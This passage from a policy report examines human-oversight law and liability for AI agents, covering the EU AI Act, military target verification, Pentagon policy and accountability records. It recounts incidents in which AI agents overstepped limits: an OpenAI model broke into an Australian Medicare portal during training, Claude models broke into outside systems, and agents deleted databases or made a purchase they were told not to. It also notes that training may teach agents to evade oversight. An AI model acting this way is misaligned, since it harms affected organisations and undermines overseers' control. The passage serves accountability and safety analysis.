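An organization that decides for itself can drop a review that costs more than it saves. A law can take that choice away, but a lot depends on what the law demands. For the shop's administrator, a rule could take three forms:

- It could require that she be able to intervene. A working stop button is enough, even if she never looks at the screen.
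- It could require that she decide. Clicking "Approve" is enough, even if she has no idea what orders-old is for.
- It could require that someone verify a particular fact, such as which programs have used the database this week. Someone has to look that up, and would then find the refund program.

Officials tend to call all of these requirements "human oversight" or "human control", so you can't tell from the label what a rule requires. A more useful test is whether the rule would have required someone to check the assumption that turned out to be false.

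### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and its Article 14 deals with human oversight. It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those people to:

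- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Most of Article 14 concerns the power to intervene. It doesn't require the overseer to look anything up before an action goes ahead. If the shop's agent were high-risk, a clear display and a working stop button might satisfy the article even though the agent deleted orders-old.

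A court could read the requirement for effective oversight more strictly and decide that nobody can effectively oversee deletions on a screen that doesn't show which programs use each database. That would create a duty to design a better screen, but the person using it could still approve deletions without reading it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. A training session or a warning might be enough to meet that requirement. The article doesn't require anyone to plant errors and measure how many the overseers catch.

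One paragraph does require people to verify a fact about a target, namely whether a remote biometric identification system has matched the right person. Such a system might compare a face in a crowd against a database. The organization using it may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

However, the two-person check doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

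Requiring two people also doesn't guarantee two independent checks. A recital in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. If they compare the same blurred photograph, they could easily make the same mistake.

### When does Article 14 apply, and to which agents?

The duties for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or credit assessment, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The lawmakers said that delays with technical standards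 and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions cover them. An agent is therefore high-risk if its intended purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, regardless of how much it can do without supervision.

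The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give many examples. Applied to agents, they suggest these answers:

| What the agent is for | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Stopping equipment at a power company to prevent a fire | Yes, if the country has designated the company as critical |
| Blocking intruders on the same company's network | No, if the agent does only cybersecurity |
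| Managing support tickets for a cloud provider | No |
| Cleaning up a shop's databases | No |

An agent that blocks intruders can make the same kind of false threat assessment that cut off the shop's refund program. But the draft guidelines exclude purely cybersecurity tools from the critical-infrastructure class, even those that neutralize attacks in real time. The Commission reasons that a safety component must directly protect people or property from physical harm, which these tools don't do.

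The case of Amazon's coding agent Kiro probably falls outside the high-risk category as well. Cloud computing counts as critical digital infrastructure, but the draft's example of a high-risk system in that area controls fire alarms. Deleting an environment can interrupt a service for 13 hours without physically endangering anyone. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems meant only for automation, convenience or more efficient service.

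Under the draft, a provider also can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a human approval step. The Commission would treat several agents as a single system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring decision among five agents.

A general-purpose agent could be high-risk by default. If its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising contradicted it. A customer can also take on a provider's duties by giving an ordinary agent a high-risk job, as the shop would if it had its database agent choose whom to hire.

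These guidelines are a draft and wouldn't bind anyone even in final form, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) sorts agents into nine categories by how organizations deploy them and identifies which rules their actions trigger. It also warns that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, may teach an agent to evade oversight.

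Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because people deploy agents precisely so that the agents can work largely on their own. They also argue that Article 15's requirement that high-risk systems be appropriately accurate is a poor fit, because many of an agent's tasks, such as dividing limited housing assistance among applicants, have no single correct answer.

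That objection is weaker for the errors discussed here, because a question such as whether the refund program reads orders-old has one correct answer. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors in their environment, which could support a duty to design for stale records. However, it covers how the provider builds the system and doesn't require anyone to check a record on a given day.

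The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it has no bearing on military targeting software.

### The duty to verify a military target

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not civilian. If it later becomes apparent that the target isn't military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

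This rule passes the test for the school in Minab, because the false assumption was that the building was military, and the treaty requires planners to verify whether a target is military. A signature from a commander of any rank would not satisfy the rule.

Under Article 52 of the same treaty, if there is doubt about whether a school or another normally civilian building is in military use, the attacker must presume that it isn't. But someone who sees the building listed as "military" in an official record may have no doubt, so the presumption can't replace the duty to verify.

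The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it doesn't bind them as a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states even if they haven't joined the treaty. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which Woodcock and Dorsey cite alongside Article 57, also requires feasible precautions. Under a 2023 revision, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The manual gives the department's view of the law and isn't a statute. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about how much checking is feasible.

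"Feasible" means practically possible given the circumstances, including military needs. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that AI will lower this standard. Once a force routinely approves targets within minutes, spending an hour on one target may start to look unreasonable, even though the force's own software created the hurry.

Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets attacked within 96 hours early in recent operations, 2,000 of them generated by Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That is about 52 targets an hour. A five-minute search of maps and websites for each target would have kept fewer than five people busy at a time, which any large military could manage. A thorough four-hour review of each would have needed about 208 people at work at all times. They also report an ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, at which rate even the five-minute search would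 need 83 people at a time.

Based on this arithmetic, a quick outside check seems feasible at almost any realistic pace. Whoever sets the pace decides how thorough a review can be. Planners have more time to check a fixed building than a moving launcher, so for a school, a short search may not amount to doing everything feasible.

A reasonable mistake doesn't break the rule. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available, and whether the actual commander knew or should have known of the danger. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that analysts' earlier warnings suggest commanders should have known the school might be misclassified. They say relying on information known to be outdated is arguably reckless. Their argument is stronger against an institution that ignored warnings about its database than against an individual officer who never saw them.

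A duty to verify, such as the one in Article 57, also needs someone to confirm that the verification took place. US military doctrine already required a check of the building's current status before the strike, but the false label remained.

### Human judgment at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons is an internal policy that binds the department, though the department can change or waive it. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation, so the directive doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each target.

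The directive does require rigorous testing of a weapon's hardware and software, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get an operator's input. These checks could catch a missile that strays from its coordinates, but they wouldn't reveal that there is a school at those coordinates.

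The directive also does not cover much of the software in this report. It applies to weapon systems, but Maven is a planning program that recommends targets to people. The directive expressly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a military version of the agents that broke into real companies.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". If that is accurate, it shows only that the military has followed a rule about who decides. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports for CNN that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where AI can be used in the steps before a strike.

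Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments with approval prompts support that concern, although they involved coding and errands rather than military targeting.

The case for speed is that a commander who waits for a second source while an enemy prepares to fire may lose soldiers or civilians of his own. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a repeated loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop first has an advantage. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told CNN that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders will have to go through this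 loop.

This is a good reason to verify faster, which software can help with, but a weaker reason to skip verification, because a quick strike on the wrong building doesn't hurt the enemy.

*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) describes steps by senators to put firmer limits on how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, and argues that important gaps remain. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing what legislators should ask defense officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

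### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow the military to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, but he didn't object to military use of Claude in general.

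The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a supplier setting conditions on military operations, which it considered a matter for the law and commanders. By May the two sides were in what Lyngaas calls a messy legal battle.

Each position has some merit. A company that knows how its model fails has good reason to rule out uses it considers unsafe, especially when the law sets few explicit limits. But a private firm is not accountable to voters, and officers can't easily plan around restrictions that vary by supplier.

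Both sides of the dispute said that people should stay involved in targeting, but neither position would have required anyone to check what the building in Minab was. Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons would have allowed Claude's reported role, because people chose to strike the building.

Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that the dispute was mainly about speed. He compared the Pentagon's approach to sprinting with scissors. Speed seems to have had more to do with what went wrong in Minab than whether a person made the final choice, although the false label predated the rush.

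### Guidance and a bill for ordinary agents

Rules written specifically for agents are mostly voluntary or still proposals. The most developed is Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. It advises organizations to limit in advance what an agent can access and to require a person's approval at set checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking over time whether oversight still works.

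Under this framework, the shop would have asked its administrator before deleting orders-old. But the rule is only about who decides, and she might well have approved the deletion. The advice to check the oversight itself is more promising, because the shop could plant wrong targets in its own prompts and count how often she notices.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft concept paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026, but it doesn't impose requirements. It raises the questions of how an agent can prove its authority, how to connect that authority to a person, and how to produce records that others can verify (Luitel, 2026, *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*). Its first phase covers agents inside organizations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

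Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026. The bill concerns agents that act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. It would generally require these agents to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent.

Luitel applies the bill to a small purchase. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer records an order through the user's account, the agent company records the instruction, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The bill wouldn't expressly require the companies to link their records.

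He proposes instead turning the instruction into limits that other companies can enforce: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and give no other agent the power to buy. The user would see and approve these limits before the agent starts. The agent company would digitally sign a record of them, and the retailer would check that record at the checkout and refuse the sale. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already creates some of the records this would need, though it doesn't determine who bears a loss.

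This would improve on a login that works for everything, because the retailer would have to verify whether the user authorized a purchase. It works well for the shirt because "buy nothing" needs no further knowledge. The shop's instruction is harder to convert, because if the signed record reads "delete the old test database", the database service can't determine which database that is, and the agent could still fill in "orders-old". As Luitel describes them, none of these documents would require anyone to find out what the database was for.

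## Who answers when a checked action turns out wrong?

If nobody has to find out what orders-old is for, the shop's administrator may well approve its deletion, and hundreds of customers won't get their refunds. Holding someone accountable for that could mean four different things:

- They explain what happened.
- They repair the harm, for example by reconstructing the refund records.
- They pay for it.
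- They face punishment, such as dismissal, a fine or prison.

One person rarely does all four. The agent's developer may be best placed to explain why it picked orders-old, while only the hosting company has a copy to restore. Several parties could share responsibility, because each controlled something different:

| Party | What it controlled in the shop's case |
|---|---|
| **Approver** | The answer to the prompt |
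| **Operator** (the organization that runs the agent) | The agent's full admin rights and the number of prompts the administrator had to answer |
| **Developer** | How the agent chooses a target and what the prompt displays |
| **Vendor** | Whether the hosting service keeps a deleted database for a few days |
| **Supplier of the false data** | The name "orders-old", which someone gave to a database in daily use |

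The approver is the easiest to find, because her name is in the log next to the word "approved".

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this problem the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

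A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits the idea fairly well. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. US safety investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classed her as a pedestrian. They also criticized Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of test drivers. Uber settled with her relatives. One prosecutor's office found no basis for charging the company. Another charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

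Vasquez was partly to blame, since she had been looking at her phone, which the investigators named as the probable cause of the crash. But punishing her did nothing about two other problems. Uber had recently cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and people tend to stop paying attention when a machine rarely needs their help.

The usual reply to Elish is that a named person has to be answerable. If a bad approval has no consequences for the administrator, she has little reason to spend a minute looking up what orders-old is for. There is some evidence that accountability makes people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do simulated flying tasks with an unreliable computer aid. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from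 trusting the aid. Having to answer for other things, such as response time, didn't help in the same way. An earlier experiment with professional pilots found that imposed accountability had no effect, although pilots who felt more accountable checked more.

Naming an approver seems useful if she is held accountable for whether her approvals are correct. An administrator whose manager instead tracks how quickly she clears prompts will learn to clear them quickly.

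### When is it fair to blame the approver?

It is fair to blame the approver only if she has at least four things. She needs information, either from evidence in the prompt or from a practical way to look it up, and enough time to use it. She needs the skill to understand it, which few people have if the prompt contains a script. She also needs the power to refuse, which she lacks if refusing would get her into trouble or if the agent then does the same thing another way.

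If an administrator lacks the information, time or freedom to disagree when she checks an action, some of the blame should move to whoever could have provided it. The developer chooses a prompt that reads only "Delete orders-old?", and the shop gives the administrator 200 prompts to answer before lunch. She has a much weaker excuse if she had the refund program's activity on her screen, time to read it and no pressure to agree.

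Accident investigators sometimes use a substitution test, in which they ask whether another competent person in the same position would have made the same mistake. Most of the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, though they had nothing of their own at stake. If most competent users would approve a given prompt, replacing the user who approved it won't prevent the next accident.

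### The Medicare portal

In the best-documented case of 2026, there was no approver to blame. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model broke into an old Services Australia website during internal training and evaluation. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and researchers used the website to look up aggregate statistics. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model's task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities.

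Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of official emails and messages. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare portal. Without an account or password, it got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. The portal was separate from the systems that hold patients' records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any of those records.

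This looks more like overreach than a mistaken target. The agent was looking in a sensible place, but nobody had authorized it to get around the portal's blocks. The published accounts don't establish whether it believed it was allowed to.

OpenAI discovered the break-in on August 11, while reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face breach. Stone (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that this was 54 days after the break-in, and that OpenAI took another 30 days to notify anyone in Australia. OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips on September 10. The email's opening described "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity" (TechRadar, *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*), which a busy employee could have taken for a routine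 bug report.

The government was slow too. Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours later. It confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office found out on September 19, and he told the public on September 24.

OpenAI's explanation also changed. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister on September 18 said the same. That reassurance depended at least partly on OpenAI, whose model had broken in, and the agency's staff were still comparing their logs with the company's account. Ten days later, OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). By then, the company said the model had accessed credentials, according to Anews.

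At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He also agreed that the break-in might never have become known without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear.

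OpenAI took a month to send a notice that it then had to correct, and the portal stayed online in the meantime. Waiting for the facts can be reasonable, since a hasty notice can mislead people, but Kwon said OpenAI now notifies people even when it has only partial information. OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

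Australian officials did most of the repair work. OpenAI offered the agencies technical support, but there is no public sign that it has paid for their time. Stone asked officials what the response had cost in staff time and outside help, and nobody could tell him. He argues that claims about AI's efficiency should include these costs, because otherwise work a company has passed to others looks like work saved.

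### Why has nobody been punished?

Australia's federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article says the agent broke no current law, but no court has tested that.

A prosecution would be difficult. Under Australia's Criminal Code, the offence of unauthorized access to restricted data requires that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorized. A company can commit the offence, but the model isn't a legal person, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended a break-in.

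On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the case. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). Prosecutors would examine the company's precautions instead of looking for someone who intended the harm. As described, the offence would cover developers. That includes OpenAI, which was both developer and operator here, but a shop that gave someone else's agent far too much access might not be covered.

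The Australian government also plans to create a regulator and make incident reporting mandatory, with legislation due in Parliament in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that reporting is currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Australia learned of this incident only because OpenAI searched its records and reported what it found, so heavy penalties could discourage companies from looking for incidents. According to Head Topics, companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties. That seems sensible as long as they can still be penalized for the harm itself, because otherwise a company could excuse any earlier carelessness by reporting promptly.

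### When several parties share the fault

In the Claude incidents, Anthropic described the untested network as a failure it shared with Irregular, the firm that built the test environment. This is fairly candid, since Anthropic didn't put all the blame on its contractor. But when two companies share responsibility for a check, each can easily leave it to the other. A contract could prevent this by naming one person who must try to open an outside website before the test starts. The organizations that the models broke into would still need to know which company to ask for compensation.

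Responsibility for the strike on the school in Minab is spread much more widely, among the DIA, Centcom's reviewers and commanders, and possibly Palantir. The investigation has not been published, so even an explanation, the first kind of accountability, is missing.

Families of those killed would probably lose in American courts. US law bars claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime or from events in a foreign country. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, victims' relatives sued the government and the companies that made the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against all of them in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The United States paid Iran $61.8 million for the victims in a 1996 settlement.

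After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other people. A government can therefore compensate victims before investigators agree on who was at fault, and one that wants to compensate the families in Minab could do so now.

### What liability law covers

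The rules on payment come mostly from laws that predate AI agents. In outline, someone suing for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused them damage. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. This closely resembles the calculation of whether a review is worthwhile, except that the loss has to include other people's losses. Courts rarely apply the formula literally. Many also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the shop's customers would rely mainly on their contracts with the shop.

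Agency law makes people and companies answer for those who act on their behalf, such as an employee who signs a contract. The law's agents are persons, so the word "agent" is misleading when applied to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Software can still create obligations, because Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act, for example, allows a contract between a person and an "electronic agent". Matt Robb in Toronto might therefore have had to honor the keyboard sale that Muse agreed to on his behalf.

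The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defective agent even if nobody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive helps injured people prove their case by letting courts order the company to disclose relevant records. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive also limits the crumple zone. If a nurse approves a defective agent's wrong dose and the patient is harmed, the nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the agent's maker owes the patient, although national law may let the maker recover some of the money from the hospital. The patient's own carelessness can reduce the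 compensation.

However, the directive wouldn't cover most of the failures in this report. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes are excluded. A person whose agent wiped a folder of family photographs might have a claim, but the shop, PocketOS and Services Australia wouldn't. The directive also doesn't treat information itself as a product, so whoever wrote a false database entry usually wouldn't be liable under it, though a live data feed built into a product can count as part of that product.

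A company may also try to blame the machine. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, complained that talk of "rogue" models had distracted people from what OpenAI did in the Hugging Face breach (The National, 2026). *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) similarly objects to OpenAI's statement that its "models took actions we did not intend", because OpenAI's staff chose the task and the guardrails.

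Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or present evidence that someone else was partly at fault. A developer could therefore still try to blame the administrator who approved the action.

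Courts have decided little about who is responsible when a checked action turns out wrong. The nearest well-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. But the chatbot only gave information, and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

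No court appears to have settled whether a person who approves a misleading prompt is negligent, or how to divide a loss between that person and the prompt's designer. It is also unclear how far a developer owes a duty of care to strangers whose systems its agent breaks into. Until courts rule, contracts will settle many disputes between developers and their customers, but an outsider such as Services Australia has no contract to rely on.

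### Records that make responsibility traceable

Whatever the courts decide, they will need evidence of who knew what. For the deletion of orders-old, a useful record would contain six things:

- **The agent's identity:** the product, model version and login that ran the command.
- **A named owner:** one person at the shop who decides what the agent may do. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises organizations to appoint a named executive to be accountable for the risks of their use of AI.
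- **The scope in force:** the words "remove the old test database", who typed them and when, and the fact that they named no database.
- **The evidence relied on:** the similar name and the absence of recent connections, along with the agent's own block on the refund program.
- **What the approver saw:** the exact screen, and how long it was open before she answered.
- **The time of notice:** when the shop discovered the loss and when it told its customers.

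The fifth item can protect the approver. A log that contains only her name and the word "approved" makes her look responsible for everything, while a copy of the screen would show that the prompt didn't mention the refund program. But the same record would count against her if the program's activity was on the screen and she approved after one second.

These records are much less useful if only the developer holds them. Stone notes that AI companies have almost all the evidence an affected organization needs, which lets them influence the response and any question of liability. Services Australia had its own server logs, but it couldn't learn from them what task the agent had or what OpenAI's staff knew. The affected organization should get the relevant part of the record with the first notice, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

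Organizations also need to keep records long enough to investigate incidents discovered months later. The EU AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Six months would have been enough for the Medicare break-in, but not for the January 2026 incident involving Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found only in August. Keeping everything isn't practical for most organizations. OpenAI has been reviewing around 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. A short record of each action that changes or deletes something would be far cheaper to keep and search.

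When a company discovers a problem matters as much as when it discloses it. With better monitoring, OpenAI would have noticed the Medicare break-in sooner, but the month of silence that followed calls for a disclosure deadline.
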